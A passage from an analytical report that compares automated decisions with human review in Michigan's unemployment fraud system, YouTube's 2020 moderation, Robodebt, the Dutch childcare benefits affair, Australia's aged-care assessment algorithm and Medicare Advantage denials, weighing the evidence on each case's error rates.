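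*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count as 40,195 cases, with 85% reversed. If that total includes all of the first 22,427 cases, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the others, a lower rate than for the early cases.

One reason may be that some of the early cases came from people who had appealed. In 2015, the agency took back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a hearing before a judge and had its own staff review them. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had reviewed 7,328 of these and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%. The overturn rate among appealed cases can exceed the error rate among all cases, but appeals can't be the whole explanation. If those 7,328 cases are part of the first 22,427 and the agency reversed every finding it did not confirm, about 94% of the remaining findings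 were still reversed.

The 47.5% is an interim figure for cases that staff had handled in some way, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It is close enough to the final 44% that the difference needs no special explanation.

A more serious problem is that the agency seems to have changed how it sorted the cases. In May 2017, it described more than 20,000 decisions as made by computer alone and about 28,000 as involving staff. Three months later, the totals were 40,195 by computer alone and 22,589 involving staff. According to SBAM, a small-business association in the state, the agency reversed 43,928 findings in all. Subtracting the first 22,427 cases, 20,965 of which were reversed, leaves 40,357 cases with a reversal rate of 57%. If the extra computer-only cases had involved some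 staff work, the reversal rates would be 93% for computer-only findings and 57% for those involving staff, instead of 85% and 44%, so findings involving staff were reversed far less often under either count.

### Average wages as evidence of work

People may claim unemployment benefit only for weeks in which they earn little or nothing, but employers report wages for a whole quarter. The agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefit for the other eight weeks. His average is $500 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout and hidden his wages. The agency used this average as a proxy for what a person earned in a given week, which fails for anyone who works for only part of a quarter, including many people who have just lost a job. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged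 income in a similar way.

This proxy, averaged wages, explains why staff involvement did not help more. In the May 2017 count, the agency attributed 72% of its reversals to averaged wages, although staff had taken part in all of these cases. Excluding those reversals leaves about 1,900, or 13% of the cases reviewed. Many of the original errors therefore came from a practice that staff and computer shared. An investigator who accepted the average as evidence could review a file carefully and still reach the wrong answer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and that decision corrected more of these cases than the investigators had.

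A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get, so some of these claimants may have worked in the weeks they claimed for. The agency also says that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, though it had an interest in making its mistakes look smaller.

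False findings of fraud were serious because Michigan's penalty was four times the amount overpaid. A woman who received $1,000 too much by mistake should have had to repay only $1,000. If the agency found that she had committed fraud, she owed $5,000, which the state could take from her wages and tax refunds. An overpayment was a poor proxy for intent because comparing wage records could not show why someone had filled in a form incorrectly.

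The agency's goal may also have been at fault. Charette reports that fraud findings and fines increased the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. According to Michigan Public, the legislature used $10 million from the penalty fund to help balance the state budget. An agency that gains this much from fraud findings might be slow to look for false ones, though these figures don't prove that anyone wanted them.

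### Why the two groups may differ

The gap between 85% and 44% does not reliably measure the benefit of human involvement, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The computer identified every case and referred some to an investigator, and the agency's announcements do not explain how it chose them. If staff received the cases with the strongest signs of fraud, their findings would have held up better even if their review added nothing. The comparison understates their contribution if they received the confusing cases instead.

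The cases also differed in what the agency knew. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who had moved or could not use the online system may have been harder to reach, and so more likely to have their cases decided by computer alone. Part of the gap could therefore reflect whether claimants had a chance to explain themselves.

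Michigan's figures do not allow a proper before-and-after comparison of MiDAS and the older system it replaced. The agency's review covers only October 2013 to August 2015. Nobody has published a similar review of the findings staff made before MiDAS, so the usual reversal rate for human decisions is unknown.

Appeals give a rough idea of what happened afterwards. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* cites the state auditor's finding that, on appeal, only 8% of the computer's fraud findings were upheld and 64% were reversed or dismissed. In the year to September 2016, when staff again made the decisions, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions. But the 41% covers decisions of all kinds, not only fraud, and none of these figures include people who didn't appeal.

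By August 2017, the agency had begun to refund more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, according to Carr, a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes. The agency eventually reversed the findings, but the reviews came too late to prevent the damage to these people.

### YouTube without its usual reviewers

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, YouTube sent home many of the people who normally checked videos that its software had identified as harmful. It let the software remove more videos by itself instead of removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, expecting that more harmless videos would be taken down by mistake. The table's figures for removals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, for appeals from MyJoyOnline, for reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice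 as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and for the success of appeals from Screen Rant. The remaining figures are calculated from these.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 25% | About 50% |
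| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed against almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the removals was wrong. The last row gives only a minimum for wrong removals, because it leaves out those that nobody appealed against. If uploaders appealed against half of the wrong removals, about 320,000 removals in the second quarter were wrong. If they appealed against only a tenth, the number was about 1.6 million, or 14% of all removals that quarter.

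Other changes could have affected the results. YouTube assigned more people to appeals, and they may have corrected mistakes that it would otherwise have missed. Uploads also increased, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, but YouTube did not disclose by how much. The first quarter also includes the last weeks of March, when the new arrangement had already begun. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes April to June as the company's first full quarter under that arrangement.

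The comparison also combines two decisions by YouTube, to remove a human check and to accept more wrongful removals in order to miss less harmful material. A company that lost the same reviewers but set its software to remove only the clearest cases would have had fewer wrongful removals and left more harmful videos online. Appeals can't show whether YouTube's choice was worthwhile, because nobody appeals when a harmful video stays up. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos, but this figure doesn't show whether the choice was worthwhile either, because software can be the first to detect a video whether or not a person then checks it.

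Facebook also sent many moderators home, but its enforcement fell, as International Business Times notes. The kind of error a platform made after losing reviewers therefore depended on what it did with posts that nobody was available to review. YouTube took more of them down, while Facebook seems to have left more of them up.

Appeals on Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook owns, show that a company that loses reviewers can also lose its way of measuring errors. The digital-rights group EFF found that Instagram users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020. In the second quarter, after warning users that it might not consider appeals, the company recorded none on Instagram. Removals of alleged terrorist content fell much less, from about 440,000 to more than 380,000. Since most reinstatements normally result from appeals, a drop in reinstated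 posts during these months would not show whether the software had become more accurate.

YouTube began bringing back its human moderators later in 2020. YouGov cites a Financial Times report that the automated systems had been over-zealous, and the view of YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, that computers do not understand cultural context the way people do. Cultural context is a form of soft information, which a reviewer can often get by watching the video. A flight record, by contrast, could not have shown HMRC's temporary staff that the family had never boarded.

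## Public inquiries into welfare and care decisions

Most of the figures in the before-and-after comparisons came from the institutions that had cut the review. A public inquiry can usually get evidence beyond such figures by requiring officials to hand over emails and answer questions. It can then establish who knew that a proxy was faulty, which checks an office removed and why the office went ahead despite warnings. But an inquiry has no comparison group, so while it can show that people lost money after an office dropped a check, it cannot show how many would have lost money anyway. It also cannot establish how often similar systems fail, because governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that seem to work.

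### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because those earnings determined that fortnight's payment. The tax office's figures, however, covered the whole year. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over reported earnings as a sign of overpayment. The average was a proxy for what someone had earned while on benefit, much like the averaged quarterly wages in Michigan. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

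Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and receives a benefit for the other 13. While on benefit she correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified version of the real rules), the overpayment appears to be

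$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 5{,}525$$

She owes nothing. Her tax record and benefit reports are both accurate, and the apparent debt of A$5,525 comes entirely from dividing her annual income by 26.

Government computers had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt, but staff chose about 20,000 mismatches a year to investigate. They could ask the recipient for payslips, or use the department's legal powers to get them from the employer. From 2016 an online system sent the first letters, at up to 20,000 a week. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the system generally calculated a debt from their average income, which staff had previously done only sometimes. In iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, describes a cycle that was automatic from the data match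 to the debt notice.

The recipient therefore had to disprove a debt that nobody had established. Some letters concerned jobs from more than five years earlier, and some went to old addresses. Early letters omitted the phone number of the team handling the cases. Recipients who didn't respond and had no good excuse could also face a 10% penalty.

The government had a financial reason to press on, because the 2015 budget counted on savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included the scheme. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that debts based on averages might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

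Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's next level, where decisions were published, so the ruling helped the person who had appealed but few others heard of it. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal complaints investigator, whose 2017 report criticised the scheme's fairness but did not call it unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case.

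According to the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

These totals count debts without a lawful basis, and some of the 433,000 people had probably under-reported their earnings. The government refunded averaged debts without working out what each person owed. The Commission could therefore trace how the checks disappeared more precisely than anyone can estimate how many errors they would have caught. An officer with the woman's payslips could have cleared her in minutes, but not if the officer accepted the average as evidence, as Michigan's investigators did.

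### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority kept officials involved in checking claims for childcare allowance. The allowance covers much of the cost of childcare for working parents, and the authority pays it in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it used a model to score new applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. Its score was a proxy for the chance that a claim was wrong, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful.

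Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains that the officials could clear a family but were not told why the model had given it a high score. An official who knows only that an application is suspicious has to look for something wrong with it, and a year of childcare paperwork often lacks a signature or receipt. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, describes parents who repeatedly sent in documents without learning what was missing.

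The authority's next step, reclaiming the allowance, did more damage. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €11,000 and the parent should pay €1,000, but she can only prove that she paid €900. The authority would reclaim the whole €11,000 because she had not shown that she paid her full share. An official could establish every fact correctly and still bill her €11,000 over a gap of €100. In this example the fault lies in the authority's goal rather than in the proxy or the review. The country's highest administrative court accepted the practice until October 2019.

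Officials were also under pressure to find fraud. In 2013 news broke that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and leave, and politicians demanded a tougher approach. The authority set up a fraud team that had to recover enough money to justify its cost. If officials decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not use the normal repayment plan, which would have left her enough to live on.

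As in Australia, someone inside the government had identified the problem early. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families from the same group. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the committee's report, and the government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. The first estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000.

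The number of recognised parents doesn't measure the model's errors, because parents have to apply for recognition and many of them came to officials' attention in other ways. The 232 families had all used one childminding agency, and the authority had stopped their payments because it suspected the agency. The affair is strong evidence that officials can do great harm even when they examine individual cases, but it shows much less clearly how much of the harm began with an algorithm.

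### Home care and the Integrated Assessment Tool

Two years after the Robodebt report, another Australian department stopped letting its staff decide how much care to fund for older people. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the amount for each person in the government's Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters answers about health, mobility and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire*, a commentary that Hindustan Times carried in April 2026, puts the funding at A$10,731 a year for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority in the queue.

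The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told HelloCare (2025) that the funding algorithm follows rules and is not artificial intelligence. Internal papers in the department's *Dot points on override* (2026), which it had to release under freedom-of-information law, describe three steps. The algorithm considers what people can do for themselves, how far their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make their care more complex. Public rules set out the first two steps but not the equations for the third.

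The funding level is a proxy for the care a person needs to live safely at home. The best way to test it would be to follow people who receive different amounts of care and see how they fare. The April commentary found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts had instead used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and experts disagree about such estimates.

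The department had told assessors in May 2025 that they could accept or adjust the result. Its manual for November forbade adjustments, and its reply to journalists who asked why did not explain the change, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software, so the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers.

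In talking points for those organisations, the department responded to concerns that it was removing clinical judgement by citing the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm. It had collected them in a 2023 trial and hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. But Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside funding decisions, and listed the possible presence of a human decision-maker as a limitation of its opinion. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough for that person to be removed. Some of the data were also sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. The trial therefore can't justify removing the override, although these gaps don't show that the algorithm is inaccurate.

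### The department's reasons

The department's main reason was consistency. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Greg Pugh, a senior official, told a 2026 Senate inquiry that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors placed 20% to 25% of applicants on the highest of the four levels, but up to 60% in some parts of the country. Pugh added that recipients had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funding, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

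This argument is serious and resembles Meehl's case for rules over experts. Gaps as large as 20% and 60% are hard to explain by differences in frailty alone. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave money unspent because no nearby provider has staff. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a single rule repeats its mistakes in every similar case. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress fast, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. A fixed formula also doesn't make the assessment answers consistent, because people still collect them, and they conducted about 24% of the assessments by telephone.

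At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessment delegate, the official who formally approves each result, was for. Julia Atkinson, another official, answered that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had completed the tool properly. She said that assessing someone with complex needs can take three hours. During that time the assessor can type notes into free-text boxes, but the algorithm that sets the budget does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the budget is set.

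It is unclear when the government decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic reports that, according to the hearing, the decision came before the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guide in which the department promised assessors an override was about a year out of date when issued. Officials also told the inquiry that the law forbids overrides, but Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that the relevant rule, 81-10, does not mention them. Scarr sits on the committee that examined the rules before they took effect, and said that nothing had suggested to its members that assessors would lose this power. The department reads the rule as defining each level so precisely that no other answer is possible.

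### Reviews and changed decisions

Applicants can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Pugh told the inquiry that it had received about 800 requests, finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. By early June 2026 there were 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department had finalised 606 of them:

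| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

The department changed 22% of all the decisions in finalised requests, or 59% if only the 224 decisions that it either changed or affirmed are counted. Either figure could accurately be quoted as the overturn rate.

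The department completed more than 200,000 aged care assessments in 2024–25, and if it has kept up that pace, fewer than 1% of applicants have asked for a review. The government cites the low rate as a sign that the system works. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) notes that others in the sector think older people find the review process difficult and unfamiliar. A reviewer presumably has to apply the same rules as the delegate. If so, she can correct a wrong answer on the form, but she can't change the level when the answers are right and the formula undervalues them. Reviews would then mostly find data errors and miss failures of the proxy.

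Other figures come from organisations with an interest in the result. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but these don't show how often errors occur. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports one provider's claim that 37% of its requests to raise a client's level now fail, when almost none failed before. The earlier success rate could mean that the provider asked only when the need was obvious, or that assessors rarely refused, which the department says was the problem.

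### Attempts to restore the override

From 29 June 2026, the first change lets a delegate who finds a mistake send a completed assessment back to the assessor, who corrects the answers and runs the algorithm again. The formula is the same, and the delegate sees both results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the function "a potential workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It should help when, for example, an assessor has forgotten to record a fall. An assessor who believes that the answers are right but the level is wrong can only accept the level or falsify the answers until the level rises. Falsifying them would let her judgement determine the level, but it would also create false records, which the department may later use to refine the algorithm.

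On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to bring back the override, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. The bill would let a qualified assessor change a result that she believes understates someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claims that the algorithm consistently underestimates need. If so, a power to correct results upwards is the right remedy. But it would not correct results that are too generous, and because assessors could only raise results, their random errors would add to the cost.

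Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. More than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages at the end of June. Moving all of them up a level would cost between A$2 billion and A$8 billion a year, so reaching the minister's estimate would require either a huge number of overrides by assessors or costs that build up over several years.

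Rae offered a narrower option that would let delegates refer unusual cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. He expected this to help a "small number of people". The government now plans to start the exceptional-circumstances route in January 2027.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports a finding that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. One was to give people a plain explanation and a route to review, and to publish the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether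 outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results. A year earlier, a department official had written that such scrutiny was possible because the algorithm "is not a black box model".

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate. His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) retells one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, and cautions that a single account is not a statistical assessment. The Ombudsman's report is good evidence about the law, the explanations and the handling of complaints, but it does not establish how accurate the algorithm is.

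The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it. A Senate committee has since called for a similar change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. For now, the algorithm's level stands. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

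### What staff could change

| System | Degree of review | What staff lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Usually on appeal only | Payslips, and any part in most cases |
| Dutch childcare allowance | An official examined each high-scoring application | The reason for the score, and a rule that allowed partial recovery |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | A delegate approves each case | Authority to change the funding level |

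The Netherlands had the most review, but families there still faced demands that were often for tens of thousands of euros. Robodebt had almost no review before a debt took effect. IAT assessors have more time with each person than most reviewers get, and they learn a great deal, but their review of the funding level is nominal because they cannot act on what they learn.

In all three cases, an appeal could correct one person's result but leave the rule in place for everyone else. Robodebt's tribunal rulings stayed unpublished, the Dutch court upheld all-or-nothing recovery for years, and a reviewer of home care decisions probably has to use the same formula that produced the disputed decision.

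Australia's disability insurance scheme might provide the comparison that the inquiries lack. Its software proposes a typical package of support based on a person's age, disability and level of function, but staff can change the package and an official must approve it. iTnews describes this arrangement but does not report how often staff change the package, or whether people do better when they change it.

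## Cases where a person signs off without checking

Many reviewers, unlike Australia's home care assessors, have both the training and the authority to overrule a program. Their review can still be nominal if their employer rewards speed or agreement with the program, or if they trust it too much.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether it accepted the tests and treatments on each bill for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed a refusal to pay, often for a whole batch of claims at once. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system dealt with routine, low-cost tests that patients had already received, so nobody went without care.

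Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor is supposed to decide. If the rule is only that two codes must match, a computer can apply it, and the doctor's signature adds nothing however long she takes. If she is supposed to judge whether this patient needed the test, she has to open the file, and she can't do that in 1.2 seconds.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. Doctors must ask the insurer for approval before providing many services, a step called prior authorisation. Insurers are especially strict about post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that some patients need after leaving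 hospital. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by Democratic majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest insurers. The table shows the share of requests that two of these insurers denied. The CVS totals are calculated from its denial rates for each type of facility.

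| Year | UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | CVS, all post-acute care | UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | CVS, nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 24% | 1.4% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 25% | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 25% | 7.3% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 26% | 12.6% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed between 2019 and 2022, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators collected only that figure, so they could not see the rise in post-acute denials.

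In spring 2021, an internal UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that would approve some requests automatically and leave the rest for staff. According to the minutes, early tests had sped up handling and increased denials, and the company attributed the extra denials to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. The committee also approved a tool that points the doctor or nurse to the relevant parts of a patient's records, which had cut six to ten minutes from each review. The same year, UnitedHealthcare began moving requests for post-acute care to naviHealth, a sister company whose nH Predict algorithm estimates how much care a patient will need.

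All three insurers told the Senate subcommittee that their automated systems could only approve requests, and that a doctor made every final denial on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare added that nH Predict did not decide on admissions, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. The documents are consistent with the insurers' account of who signed the denials. In UnitedHealthcare's test, clinicians made the denials, but they denied requests more often when they used the model.

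A tool that finds evidence against a request can make a reviewer more accurate by showing her something important she had overlooked, or less accurate by drawing her attention away from evidence in the patient's favour. The denial rate rises in both cases, but a blind second review of the same requests could show whether accuracy had improved. The minutes describe the extra denials as "validated", but the subcommittee's account of them mentions no such review.

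The figures also do not show that algorithms caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had already tripled in 2020, before naviHealth took over those requests. CVS also developed several automated systems, but its rate stayed level. CVS's rate was higher than UnitedHealthcare's throughout, so UnitedHealthcare may have started out unusually lenient, and some of its rise may reflect it becoming more like its competitors. This can't explain the whole change, because by 2022 UnitedHealthcare denied 71% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with 48% at CVS. The pandemic complicates all these comparisons, since the government relaxed some admission rules in March 2020 and insurers suspended some of their own checks.

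At Humana, the third insurer, denials increased without any demonstrated use of automation. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose from 40% in 2020 to 61% in 2022. Much of this rise was a return to the 2019 rate of 57%. But late in 2021 the company also held two training sessions, each for more than 120 reviewers, where it stressed the high cost of these hospitals and advised reviewers on how to explain a denial. At a smaller session in June 2020, seven reviewers considered the same request, and four voted to deny it and three to approve it. When trained staff disagree this much, an employer can change many decisions by changing what it emphasises.

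A system that can only approve requests may still influence which patients get care, because someone has to decide how readily it approves them. CVS tested a model on nearly half a million past requests, and counted an automatic approval as a mistake if its staff thought the request should have been denied. At a cautious setting, the mistake rate was 1.5% and CVS would have saved about $3.6 million. At a more generous setting, the rate was 2.1% and CVS would have lost more than $400,000. The calculation weighed staff time against the cost of extra care. It treated the staff's denials as correct, so it did not count wrongful denials as errors. CVS did not use the model for admissions in the years the subcommittee studied. It introduced the model in May 2023, for nursing facilities only.

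### What successful appeals show

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to 19 insurers for nursing facilities in June 2024. These insurers have about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care doctors. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

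Out of 1,000 denials, therefore, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of these succeeded. If the insurers were right to give way, at least 17% of the denials were wrong. The true share could be as high as 99%, because nobody reconsidered the other 820. A better method is to sample denials whether or not anyone appealed, as the inspector general's staff did in an earlier review of denials from 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That sample covered many kinds of care, so the 13% does not apply directly to nursing facilities.

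Even the minimum of 17% is correct only if each successful appeal exposed a mistake. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, offers another explanation for why appeals succeed. When an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, this lowers the insurer's star rating, which the government publishes to help people choose a plan. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheapest to deny requests and then approve any that are appealed. Some of those approvals might be for requests it was right to deny, but the practice would still deny care to people who don't appeal. Some appeals may also succeed because the doctor supplies a document that was missing from the first request.

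The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that processed their own requests denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, slightly more than the 95% overall. naviHealth's methods may have contributed to its higher denial rate, but so may differences in patients, because requests were not assigned to contractors at random. The type of patient clearly mattered, since insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of all others.

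In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the company had reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. They also argued that the effect of prior authorisation on post-acute care had, if anything, grown since 2022. UnitedHealthcare's own rates do not support the second claim. In June 2024 it denied 12.9% of requests for nursing facilities, about the same as in 2022, and 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, lower than before.

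Nursing facilities are also unusual. KFF reports that appeals succeeded 43% of the time for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term hospitals. The rate for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). Even patients who eventually won were harmed, because an initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average.

Insurers have also tried to predict who will appeal. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff met to discuss using machine learning to identify post-acute cases likely to end in an appeal. They said the aim was to get the decision right early, which better information at the start could help them do. But if an insurer used such predictions to approve only the people likely to object, it would face fewer successful appeals while still denying care to patients with equally good claims. CVS also planned to predict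 how many appeals its denials would cause, but never used the model.

### Targets for the reviewers

Employers may reward reviewers for something easier to count than correct decisions, such as short handling times. Suppose a nurse must complete four reviews an hour. When a patient's records are unclear, she can call the hospital and miss her target, or accept what the program has highlighted and meet it. Her employer has given her a reason not to look for information beyond the records, even without telling her to follow the program.

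Some targets reward agreement with the program itself. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told case managers to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 3% of the length that nH Predict estimated, and later within 1%. The company maintained that the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage. A document obtained by the Senate subcommittee projected that one patient, admitted in June 2019, would need 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. For a stay of that length, the 1% target would allow a difference of about four hours. The case predates the targets that STAT described, and one case cannot show a general practice.

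Under a target like this, agreement between reviewers and the algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm is accurate. If case managers end stays when the algorithm predicts they will end, its predictions will come true whether or not patients have recovered. If the company then trains a new version on those stays, the new version will learn from decisions that the old one influenced.

CVS considered a more direct target for reviewers. It used a program called Post-Acute Analytics to reduce spending on nursing facilities. If this went well, it planned to create a team of reviewers and judge them partly by how much they reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. These reviewers would have had authority over each case but an incentive only to shorten stays. CVS ended the program in 2023. In another exchange, from January 2022, a manager wanted to send fewer unnecessary cases to the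 company's doctors. The subcommittee reads the message as linking success to how often those doctors denied care. By that measure, a doctor who approved many requests would make her colleagues' referrals look unnecessary.

These documents show what managers planned or rewarded, but not how much the rewards changed decisions. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar reviewers who worked under different targets, and none of the insurers is known to have done this.

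### Automation bias

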